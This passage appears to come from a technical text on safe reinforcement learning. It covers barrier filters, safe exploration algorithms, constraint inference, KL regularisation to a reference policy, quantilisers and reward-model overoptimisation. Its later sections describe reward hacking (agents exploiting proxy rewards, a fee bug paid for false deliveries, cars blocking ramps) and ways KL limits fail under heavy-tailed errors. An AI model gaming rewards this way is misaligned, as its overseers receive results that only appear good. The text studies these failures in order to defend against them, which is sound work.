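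When no action satisfies the condition, RL-CBF allows a shortfall ε but penalises it very heavily, so the filter chooses the action with the smallest shortfall. If ε never exceeds ε_max, h stays above −ε_max/η. With ε_max = 0.02 and η = 0.2, the pendulum could go 0.1 radians beyond its range. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show how to rule out the lack of a satisfying action beforehand for systems with linear dynamics and linear safety limits. They calculate the region in which the safety condition and the actuator limits are compatible, and identify conflicts that no choice of the final tuning parameter can remove.

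### Filters for larger systems

A system with ten state variables, each with 100 levels, has 10²⁰ states, far too many for the backward computation used for the water tank. Finding a barrier function by hand is no easier. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) start with a small set of states around a resting point, in which a simple controller provably keeps the system forever, so they don't have to describe the whole safe region. They then train a backup policy to bring the system into this set quickly, from as far away as possible, without leaving the safe states.

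During use, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. It permits only actions that preserve a safe return within a fixed time, and changes the main policy's action as little as possible to meet this condition. As long as a safe return exists, the backup policy's own action is permitted, so there is always at least one action available. No proof about the learned backup policy is needed, because the simulation checks it again at each step. A poor backup policy shrinks the permitted region without making it less safe.

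The main policy trains with the filter as its last layer, so it learns to earn reward within the permitted region. Yun and colleagues report 100% safety and higher performance than every method they compared it with, on a lane-keeping task and on a quadrotor with ten state variables that flies vertical loops. However, the guarantee assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly. A gust of wind missing from the simulation would violate that assumption, as would unexpected inflow into the water tank.

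### Inferring constraints from an expert

Each of these filters requires somebody to specify what is unsafe. When the reward is known, inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the restriction from expert behaviour. It looks for actions that the expert avoided even though they would have earned more reward.

Suppose that an experienced driver takes the slow route, which pays a fee of 6, ten times in a row, although the fast route pays 10. A common model of such choices makes each permitted route's probability proportional to exp(fee/β), where a larger β means that the driver strays from the best option more often. With β = 2 and both routes permitted, the driver takes the slow route with probability e³/(e³ + e⁵), or about 12%, so ten slow trips in a row have a probability below one in a billion. If the fast route is forbidden, that probability is 1, so the ten trips are strong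 evidence of a ban.

Avoiding a bad option is much weaker evidence that the option is forbidden. If a third route has a reward of only 1 and the fast route is forbidden, the driver would still miss the third route ten times in a row with probability 45%. Yet forbidding it too raises the probability of the data from 45% to 100%. A method that only maximises this probability therefore forbids everything the driver didn't happen to do. To prevent this, the method has to add a constraint only when it makes the data much more likely.

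Several constraints can fit the same demonstrations equally well. If drivers avoid a fast route that passes a school and crosses a weak bridge, a ban on either feature would explain their choice. The two bans differ only on other roads, such as one that passes the school but has no bridge. More trips between the same two places can't show which ban applies, but a delivery to another town might, if the most profitable road there has only one of the two features.

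The data may also fit a penalty as well as a constraint. A driver who privately counts each crash as a loss of 25 values the fast route at 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 5 and takes the slow one, as does a driver under a ban. The two behave differently only if the reward changes. If the fee rises to 12, the fast route is worth 7 to the first driver, who switches to it, while the second still takes the slow one. The supposed constraint may even be an error in the reward, for example if the fast route costs 5 more in fuel and the designer left fuel out.

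For a limit on average cost, the scale is also arbitrary, since a cost of 1 per crash with a limit of 0.05 permits the same policies as a cost of 100 with a limit of 5. The choice between the school and the bridge does matter, and a designer who can't tell which one to forbid can forbid both. The policy is then safe if either ban is the right one, but the van can't use any good road that has only the harmless feature.

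## Learning without leaving the feasible set

Shields and barrier functions require someone to describe the dangers in advance. Without that description, the learner can find out which policies are feasible only by running some of them. But if every policy it runs must be feasible, it seems to need to know which ones are feasible before it starts.

### What the learner has to know at the start

Suppose the van arrives at an unfamiliar depot with two roads. One causes a crash on 20% of trips and the other never does, but nothing shows which is which. If the van takes the left road with probability q, the expected number of crashes is 0.2q if the left road is the dangerous one and 0.2(1 − q) if the right one is. Whatever q is, at least one of these numbers is 0.1 or more, so no policy is guaranteed to stay within a limit of 0.05.

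Methods that stay feasible throughout training therefore start with prior knowledge. This may be a policy known to be safe, even if it earns little. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the limit. Or the learner may know a safe starting state and a bound on how quickly danger can change from one state to another. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) take this approach in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, and note that without some regularity of this kind, nobody can guarantee that all visited states are safe.

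The gap between the baseline's cost and the limit is its slack, which the learner can use to explore. In the original delivery example, the baseline is to drive slowly, which never causes a crash. Even if the fast route caused a crash every time, taking it on 5% of deliveries would cause 0.05 crashes per delivery, which is the limit. The van can therefore start at p = 0.05 without any data. If the slow route caused 0.04 crashes per delivery, the slack would be only 0.01, and the van would have to start at about p = 0.0104. Its first 100 fast trips would then take about 9,600 deliveries instead of 2,000.

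### Growing the certified set

The usual scheme repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the costs and transition probabilities from the data so far, with a confidence interval around each estimate.
2. Work out each policy's pessimistic cost, the highest cost that the intervals allow. The policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit form the certified set.
3. Run the certified policy with the highest optimistic return, the highest return that the intervals allow.
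4. Add the new data, which narrows the intervals, and repeat.

If the van has crashed on a share q̂ of n fast trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true crash probability of

q̂ + √( log(1/δ) / 2n ),

which is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and an observed crash rate of 0.2, the certified set grows as follows.

| Fast trips so far | Upper bound on crash probability | Largest certified p | Return |
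|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 6.20 |
| 100 | 0.322 | 0.155 | 6.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.239 | 0.209 | 6.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.212 | 0.236 | 6.94 |

A bound that must hold at every stage at once would be somewhat wider. The van approaches the best feasible policy, p = 0.25, from below.

Both fees are known here, so optimism makes no difference. If the fee for the fast route were unknown, a learner that assumed the worst might never try that route.

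### DOPE

Bura and colleagues apply the scheme to CMDPs with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. For each action in each state, their algorithm, DOPE, uses the pessimistic cost

estimated cost + β_C + H β_P,

where β_C is the uncertainty in the cost, β_P is the total uncertainty in the transition probabilities, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The factor H is there because a wrong transition probability can affect the cost of every later step. Both uncertainties shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n trials of the action.

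These surcharges discourage the trials that would reduce them. DOPE's surcharge for an untried action exceeds H, the maximum cost of a whole episode. To compensate, DOPE adds a reward bonus for rarely tried actions, which is larger when the baseline has less slack. It is also optimistic about the transitions, choosing the model in the confidence set whose best policy has the highest estimated return. This could be dangerous because the chosen model may understate the cost, but the researchers prove that the term Hβ_P covers the difference.

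Early in training, the surcharges can be so large that even the baseline fails the test, so DOPE starts with a warm-up that runs only the baseline. The warm-up gives accurate estimates of the outcomes of the baseline's actions, which shrinks their surcharges and leaves part of the slack for other actions. With slack ξ, S states and A actions, it takes a number of episodes proportional to S²AH⁴/ξ², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the slack makes the warm-up four times as long.

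With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy that DOPE runs is feasible. Its regret, the total return it loses compared with always running the best feasible policy, is at most proportional to

S H³ √(AK) / ξ

after K episodes, again ignoring logarithms. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

In one test, a wireless base station sends video to a device, and the goal is to keep the device's buffer from running empty. The station's fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 and its slow service with probability 0.1, but it may use the fast service for an average of only 5 steps out of 10. The baseline was the best policy under a stricter limit of 1 step. Over 20 runs, DOPE kept to the limit and eventually learned efficiently. OptPessLP, an earlier algorithm that is optimistic about reward but not about transitions, also kept to the limit but explored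 so little that its regret grew linearly. OptCMDP, which is optimistic without being pessimistic about cost, learned fastest but violated the limit significantly. DOPE needs a separate estimate for every state and action, so these results don't extend directly to robots with continuous states.

### Finding a way back

An agent may enter a state safely but be unable to leave it, as when a rover drives into a crater undamaged and can't climb out. In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed exploring only with policies that let the agent return from the states it visits with at least a chosen probability. According to Turchetta and colleagues, this requires solving a large linear program at every step, which is slow even for small problems.

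SafeMDP assumes the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not whether the action is safe. It models safety with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. This gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every state, and treats similar states as having similar values. Suppose safety must be at least 5, a measurement shows that it is at least 9 at a rover's position, and it can change by at most 2 per metre. Every point within (9 − 5)/2 = 2 metres is then safe. The rover can move to the edge of this area, measure again and certify more ground as safe.

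SafeMDP visits a state only if it meets three conditions:

- Its safety value is above the threshold with high confidence.
- The agent can reach it from the states already certified.
- A path leads back to those states through safe states only.

SafeMDP identifies the certified states where a favourable measurement could certify more states, and visits the most uncertain of these candidates. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without visiting an unsafe state.

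One test of SafeMDP used a 120 by 70 metre map of Martian terrain. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a limit of 25° as a safety margin. In 525 iterations, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of a crater. Without the requirement that the rover be able to return, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety condition, it assumed the terrain was flat when planning its way back, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action. A version that simply measured the most uncertain safe point stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

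The experiment supports all three conditions, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the theorem's confidence intervals would have been hundreds of times as wide as those used and the rover would hardly have moved. The researchers also tuned the smoothness settings to get both safety and useful exploration, and used only one piece of terrain.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) extends the idea to systems with continuous states, such as a pendulum that must stay upright. A policy's region of attraction is the set of states from which it returns the system to its target. The algorithm starts with a safe policy and a Gaussian-process model of the dynamics, collects data only inside its current estimate of this region, and uses the data to improve the policy and enlarge the estimate. With high probability, the estimate stays inside the true region and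 the experiments don't drive the system out of it.

A rover that must never enter an unsafe state can't cross an unsafe ravine to reach a safe plateau, however valuable the plateau is. SafeMDP's guarantee therefore covers only the safely reachable area. DOPE doesn't have this problem, because it can mix a little of a new policy into a safe one without exceeding a limit on average cost. Its regret bound compares it with the best policy in all of Γ.

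### Few violations, none at the end, or none at all

Claims that a method respects its constraints can mean different things. OptCMDP guarantees only that its total violation over K episodes grows at most in proportion to √K, so a hundred times as many episodes can produce ten times as much violation. The total counts only the amounts by which episodes exceed the limit, so cautious episodes can't offset dangerous ones, whereas they can under the average guarantees for primal-dual methods. The average violation per episode tends to zero, which is acceptable if early mistakes do little harm.

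Some methods guarantee only that the final policy is feasible. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) presents one such algorithm, which learns from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The algorithm can therefore try dangerous actions repeatedly, which is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a real road. The guarantee also holds only on average over training runs, so a single run can still return an infeasible policy.

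DOPE and SafeMDP guarantee, with high probability, no violations even during training. A robot that learns beside people needs this guarantee, but DOPE's covers only expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

### What a strict limit costs

A learner that can estimate costs only to within κ can still produce a feasible policy if it aims for a cost limit of d − κ instead of d. Bai and colleagues base their algorithm on this idea. They also show how much return the tighter limit can lose, which can be explained by considering a mixture of two policies.

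Running a policy with slack ξ in a share κ/ξ of episodes, and the best feasible policy in the rest, keeps the average cost at least κ below the original limit, so the mixture meets the tighter limit. Its expected return is lower than the best feasible policy's by κ/ξ times the difference between the two policies' returns. For the van, tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0.045 lowers p to 0.225 and the return from 7 to 6.9. The formula gives the same loss of 0.1, since κ/ξ is 0.005/0.05 = 0.1 and the two policies' returns differ by 1.

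Bai and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best return. The best previous result with zero constraint violation required 1/ε⁵. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the number of samples by 100 instead of 100,000. They also tested the algorithm in 200 runs on a small queue with two constraints. With the tighter limit, the average policy satisfied both constraints by a margin and earned about as much as it did without the tighter limit.

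Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, compare the price of strict and relaxed constraints. Both versions must come within ε of the best return, but the relaxed version may also violate each constraint by ε. With m constraints, and ignoring logarithms, their algorithm needs at most on the order of

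relaxed: m S A / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

strict: m³ S A / ( (1 − γ)⁵ ε² ξ² )

samples from a generative model. The tighter limit explains most of the difference. Discounted returns can differ by up to 1/(1 − γ), so a margin of κ can lose up to κ/(ξ(1 − γ)). To keep this loss below ε, the margin has to be ξ(1 − γ)ε, and the learner has to estimate costs that accurately. Replacing ε by this smaller number in the relaxed bound gives the strict one, apart from the powers of m.

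Suppose there are two constraints, γ is 0.99 and some policy has a slack of 10, a tenth of the largest possible discounted cost. The strict bound is then 400 times the relaxed one. With a slack of 1, it is 40,000 times as large. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the increase is unavoidable. On the same scale, Bai and colleagues' bound has a sixth power of 1/(1 − γ) but only a single factor of m, the number of constraints, so at γ = 0.99 it is smaller than the strict bound when there are more than ten constraints.

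### Sampling possible dynamics

For a system with continuous states, finding a policy's worst cost over every plausible model is usually intractable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, SBSRL, that checks a finite number of models instead. SBSRL draws M possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process. As data arrive, it moves any predictions outside the confidence interval to the interval's edge. It then looks for the policy with the highest return under the average model, subject to a slightly tightened cost limit in all M versions.

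SBSRL replaces the usual exploration bonus with another constraint. The policy must visit states and actions whose total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the most rewarding policy does so, the constraint has no effect. If no certified policy does, uncertainty is low enough to stop exploring, and the algorithm returns the best certified policy.

With enough samples, at least one version is close to the true dynamics, and the tightened limit covers the remaining difference. Vignola and colleagues prove that every policy is then feasible with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and that the final policy is nearly as good as any that the algorithm can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. But "enough" can be an enormous number. If B bounds the error in the initial model and the system has n state variables, M has to be at least about

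log(1/δ) · exp( nB²/2 ),

even before allowing for how close the nearest sample must be. With seven state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, that is 3.6 million samples. The experiments used 30 with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. The researchers describe their bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

The first tests of SBSRL used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum with a limit on its speed and swinging up a pole on a cart that has to stay near the centre. In five training runs per task, SBSRL came close to the best return and respected the limit at every iteration. These runs used a quick sampling method that the theorem doesn't cover. A different sampling method, which draws new models after each episode, exceeded the cart's limit of 1.5 by 0.025 on average in its worst test episodes.

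The neural-network version drove a remote-controlled racing car to a goal behind a barrier of tyres. The kinetic energy lost in collisions had a limit of 15, which allowed light contact. Before training, the researchers collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy. In three runs of 75 episodes, SBSRL earned more reward than this initial policy and stayed within the limit. It also stayed within its limits in five simulated environments, with 25 runs in each, while MBPO, a standard model-based method, violated some of them. In the simulations, the initial data could come from an unsafe policy, so the violation count excludes violations during that data collection.

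### When the model is wrong

Confidence intervals account for limited data, but not for a false modelling assumption. Suppose the van learns only in summer, and the crash probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in winter. After 100 summer trips, its upper bound is 0.322, which is still above the winter risk, so the van stays within the limit at 0.047 crashes per delivery. After 10,000 summer trips, the extra data has tightened the bound around the summer risk, to 0.212. The van then takes the fast route on 23.6% of deliveries and causes 0.071 crashes per delivery, well above the limit.

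A simulator creates the same danger if the designer treats its predictions as exact. Vignola and colleagues ran a version of SBSRL that enforced the limit only under the average model, without accounting for the model's uncertainty. It broke the limit on both the pendulum and the cart. On the racing car, the equivalent version had higher collision costs during training than SBSRL, although both started from the same data.

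A robust constraint requires the policy to meet the limit under every model in a chosen set F:

J_C(π, f) ≤ d for every f in F.

If the designer allows for any crash probability up to 0.3, the van may take the fast route on only 16.7% of deliveries, and its return falls from 7 to 6.67. This limit applies all year, even in summer, when the van uses only two thirds of its crash allowance. Allowing for probabilities up to 0.5 lowers the return to 6.4. The designer can't safely narrow the range of probabilities by collecting more summer data, because the range allows for changes that those data don't show.

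In SBSRL, a designer who starts from a simulator can choose B to cover the simulator's error. A larger B protects against a worse simulator but greatly increases the number of samples the theoretical guarantee requires. With seven state variables, raising B from 2 to 3 multiplies that number by about 40 million. If B is too large, no policy is safe under all the dynamics it allows, and the algorithm can't start.

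## Keeping the policy close to a reference policy

A designer who can't say what is dangerous may still know a policy that has behaved acceptably for years. The designer can keep the new policy close to this reference policy without a cost signal or a list of forbidden actions. The reference usually stays fixed, unlike the centre of a trust region.

### The reference policy, reweighted by reward

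The common method subtracts a penalty for divergence from the reward. For a single state with reference policy π₀, the problem is

max Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the price per unit of divergence. To solve it, define a new policy

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(a) turns the objective into

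β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

With the 10% driver as the reference, the odds of fast against slow are 1 to 9. The fees differ by 4, so the formula multiplies these odds by exp(4/β).

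| β | Chance of the fast route | Return | Expected crashes | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 6.62 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 23% | 6.93 | 0.046 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 45% | 7.80 | 0.090 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 86% | 9.43 | 0.172 | 1.58 |

The van's behaviour changes smoothly as the penalty on divergence from the reference policy is varied, unlike with a penalty on crashes. This is because the KL term is strictly convex, so only one policy is optimal at each penalty weight.

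A hard limit, KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K, leads to the same formula, but β is now the limit's Lagrange multiplier and takes whatever value makes the divergence equal K. For the van, a limit of 0.05 corresponds to a β of about 4.7. The two versions respond differently when the reward changes. If both fees double, a penalty with β = 4 acts as β = 2 did before, and the van drives fast 45% of the time instead of 23%. Under the hard limit, it still drives fast 21% of the time. Liu and colleagues chose a hard limit for CVPO because returns can be on any scale and a suitable penalty is hard to guess. Others keep the penalty but adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

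If actions have later consequences, Q(s, a) replaces r(a) in the formula. Q is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, minus the divergence penalties still to come. The learner can find it by treating the penalty as part of the reward, estimating Q for the current policy, reweighting, and repeating. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that this procedure converges to the best policy when the set of actions is finite.

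### Close is not the same as safe

The van stays within its limit of 0.05 crashes only if β is at least 3.64. This number can't be worked out from the KL term alone. The always-slow policy never crashes, yet its divergence from the reference is 0.105, more than that of the policy with β = 4.

The mismatch is larger when danger varies. In the weather example, the fast route is riskier on wet days but the fees are the same in any weather, so optimising with a KL penalty increases fast driving equally on wet and dry days. The best policy under the crash limit drives fast on every dry day and no wet day. Its average divergence from the 10% driver is 1.2, so a divergence limit of 0.05 excludes it.

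The two restrictions can be used together, however. With β = 2, a charge of 9 per crash brings the van back to p = 0.25 and makes that the only optimal policy. No crash charge can make it the only optimal policy without the β term.

### Learning from a fixed record

Closeness serves a different purpose when the learner has only a record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. Suppose three roads lead from a depot, and the company has records of 100 trips by a driver whose habits it knows.

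| Road | Driver's policy | Recorded trips | Average fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 60 | 6 |
| Fast | 37% | 37 | 10 |
| Harbour | 3% | 3 | 14 |

A learner that always picks the action with the best average result would send every van by the harbour road after only three trips there. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a rule that prevents this. If an action appears fewer than N times in a given state, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for it. The remaining probability goes to the best of the actions that appear at least N times. With N = 20, three trips are too few, so the van keeps taking the harbour road on 3% of trips, as under the old policy, and takes the fast road on the other 97%.

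The estimated gain is 0.6 × (10 − 6) = 2.4 per trip. It doesn't depend on the harbour average, because the old and new policies take the harbour road equally often. This is why the rule makes improvement over the old policy fairly reliable. The rule doesn't account for crashes, which rise to 0.19 per trip on the fast road alone.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the old one's by no more than

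4V/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) log(2SA·2^S/δ) ) − estimated gain,

where V bounds the size of the return and S and A count the states and actions. The bound is far too loose to choose N in practice. On their test grid of 25 squares, with four actions, γ = 0.95, N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, although no return there exceeds 1.

The experiments are more persuasive. An agent had to cross the grid, moving in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The old policy had a return of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. For each setting, the researchers generated 100,000 random datasets, trained a policy on each, and looked at both the average result and the worst 1%. Learning without the rule improved on the old policy on average, but sometimes produced catastrophic policies even from large datasets, because the old policy had taken some actions only once or twice. A method that maximised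 the worst-case return did worse still. It kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of guiding it to the goal.

A looser version of the rule also lets the new policy take a rarely seen action less often than the old one. It has no guarantee, but in the grid even the worst 1% of the policies it produced had higher returns than the old policy. On random problems with 50 states, only the two versions of the rule remained safe when the old policy was already very good. When the old policy was bad and the dataset was small, both versions were too cautious, and ordinary learning did better.

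The rule also worked with a neural network that steered a simulated helicopter, where counts were estimated from similar states because exact counts weren't available. Without the rule, the network's policy was considerably worse than the old one on average. With the rule and a threshold of 8 or more, it was better than the old one both on average and in the worst 10% of 300 runs.

Later work relaxed two features of the method. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replace the sharp threshold with a limit on policy change that tightens as local uncertainty grows. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) use data from people whose policy was never recorded. They estimate that policy from the same data, prove guarantees relative to the true policy, and report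 little loss of performance.

### Recorded behaviour with a cost limit

A value network trained on a fixed dataset will produce estimates for actions that the dataset doesn't contain. Some of these estimates are too high, and a learner that chooses the action with the highest estimate will favour those actions. Methods such as BCQ and BEAR therefore restrict the policy to actions similar to those in the dataset. Versions with a cost limit add a Lagrange multiplier to enforce it.

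Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different route with RCDT. They train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded action from the recent history and two further inputs: the reward and the cost that the rest of the run went on to collect. A user can then request a high return and a low cost, and the network produces actions that usually preceded such results. With unlimited data, the simplest version of this method would learn

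π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × P(target | s, a) / P(target | s),

where π₀ is the recorded policy. This is the reference policy reweighted once more, and an action that never occurs in the record keeps a probability of zero.

This approach is weak when few recorded runs reached the target. Bai, Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with 1/α + 2, where α is the share of recorded runs that reached the target. Lowering α from 10% to 1% raises the bound more than eightfold. RCDT therefore gives more weight to recorded runs with high return and low cost, and adds a reward estimate and an adjustable cost penalty to the training objective.

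The researchers compared methods on 34 simulated tasks with three cost limits each. On average over the three limits, plain imitation of all the records exceeded the limit in 27 tasks, which illustrates how little closeness to the reference helps when the reference is itself unsafe. BCQ with a multiplier exceeded it in 26 tasks and RCDT in 5. RCDT usually earned more than the other methods that kept costs down. TraC, which sorts recorded runs into desirable and undesirable ones, exceeded the limit in only 4 tasks but earned less. Averaging over three limits is lenient, since a policy can break the strictest one and still pass.

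### Quantilisation

The remaining arguments concern a faulty proxy reward, against which closeness to the reference policy is the main defence. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps only the top-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the reference policy's probability. It then samples from these actions in proportion to their probability under the reference policy.

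No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. For any cost c that is never negative, therefore,

E_q[c] ≤ E₀[c] / q,

where E₀ is the average under the reference policy. The bound applies to every such cost at once, including those that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the reference driver drives fast on 10% of trips and q = 0.4. The top 40% of trips then consists of all the fast trips and a third of the slow ones. The van drives fast 25% of the time and causes 0.02/0.4 = 0.05 crashes per delivery, exactly its limit. The designer had to know how often the reference driver crashes, but not which route caused the crashes.

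Now suppose that on one trip in 10,000 the driver mistakenly registers a delivery while at the depot, and that a bug in the fee system pays 100 for it. The quantiliser makes this at most 2.5 times as common, or one trip in 4,000. Under a KL penalty with β = 4, the van would do it on practically every trip, because the factor exp(100/4) far outweighs the small reference probability. A hard KL limit falls in between. A limit of log(1/0.4) = 0.92, which every quantiliser with q = 0.4 satisfies, still allows a policy that registers false deliveries on 14% of trips.

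Quantilisers give up a lot of reward in return. If the best available action is as rare as the bug, they rarely take it either. They also lose their protection if they choose each step of a long task separately. A harmful sequence of 20 choices can then be up to 2.5²⁰, or about 90 million, times as likely. Ranking complete plans avoids this but requires a reference policy that produces enough good plans to choose from.

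### How far a learned reward can be trusted

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a way to measure how much protection is needed against overoptimising the reward model. A large "gold" reward model labels the data in place of people. The researchers train a proxy reward model on those labels, then optimise the language model against the proxy while tracking the gold score.

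The gold score first rises with distance from the original model and later falls, a pattern known as over-optimisation. With d = √KL, the curve for reinforcement learning is

gold gain = d (a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at exp(a/b). The second distance is e times the first, so once the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its best value, the whole gain is gone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with another language model as judge. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the rise and fall.

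Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve and connect the peak to the amount of preference data. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any t > 0, a policy with divergence K can then gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2.

The best choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2K), so doubling the gain takes at least four times the divergence. Data set a second limit. If the reward model has seen M comparisons, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

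σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise this limit and may lead the policy to exploit errors in the proxy. A designer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data also helps only a little. With p = 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the second limit from 5.2σ to 5.6σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The results strongly support very slow growth but only weakly support the √log M formula.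 The experiments selected or reweighted answers from the original model instead of training a new policy, and no human judged the results.

### Where the policy goes, as well as what it does

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities state by state. Over a long run, small differences in these probabilities can lead the two policies to visit very different states. Suppose a patient's blood sugar moves one unit up or down at each step with equal probability under the reference policy, and a new policy raises the probability of an upward move to 55%. The divergence is only 0.005 per step, but after 400 steps the average level is 40 units higher under the new policy.

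Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose limiting the difference between occupancy measures instead. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference. To measure distance they use the χ² divergence,

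χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 ],

where μ_π and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new and reference policies.

A short argument connects the two. Scale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of this error by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

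true gain ≥ (1/r) ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

If r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation, the true reward has certainly risen as long as χ² is below 2.8. With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1.3. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy meets this condition, and the designer has to estimate r without seeing the true reward.

In practice, a second network learns to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and its confidence gives an estimate of the ratio μ_π/μ₀. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on five problems where the proxy reward had known faults. In traffic control, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and the cars learned to raise it by blocking the ramps onto the motorway. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

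| Problem | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

Both restrictions, applied as penalties in the experiments, prevented the collapse. On insulin dosing, where small errors build up, only the occupancy version improved on the reference policy. The two kinds of restriction are the same for the chatbot, because a single answer has no later states, so the chatbot row compares only χ² with KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between the two kinds of restriction to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

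The comparison somewhat overstates how well all the methods would do in practice, because each result uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer couldn't observe the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition but optimises the policy's performance under the worst-case true reward that the correlation allows.

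### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit can fail completely if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their construction raises the probability of an error above some very high t to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is exp(−t) (not heavy-tailed).

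| t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 10,000,000 |

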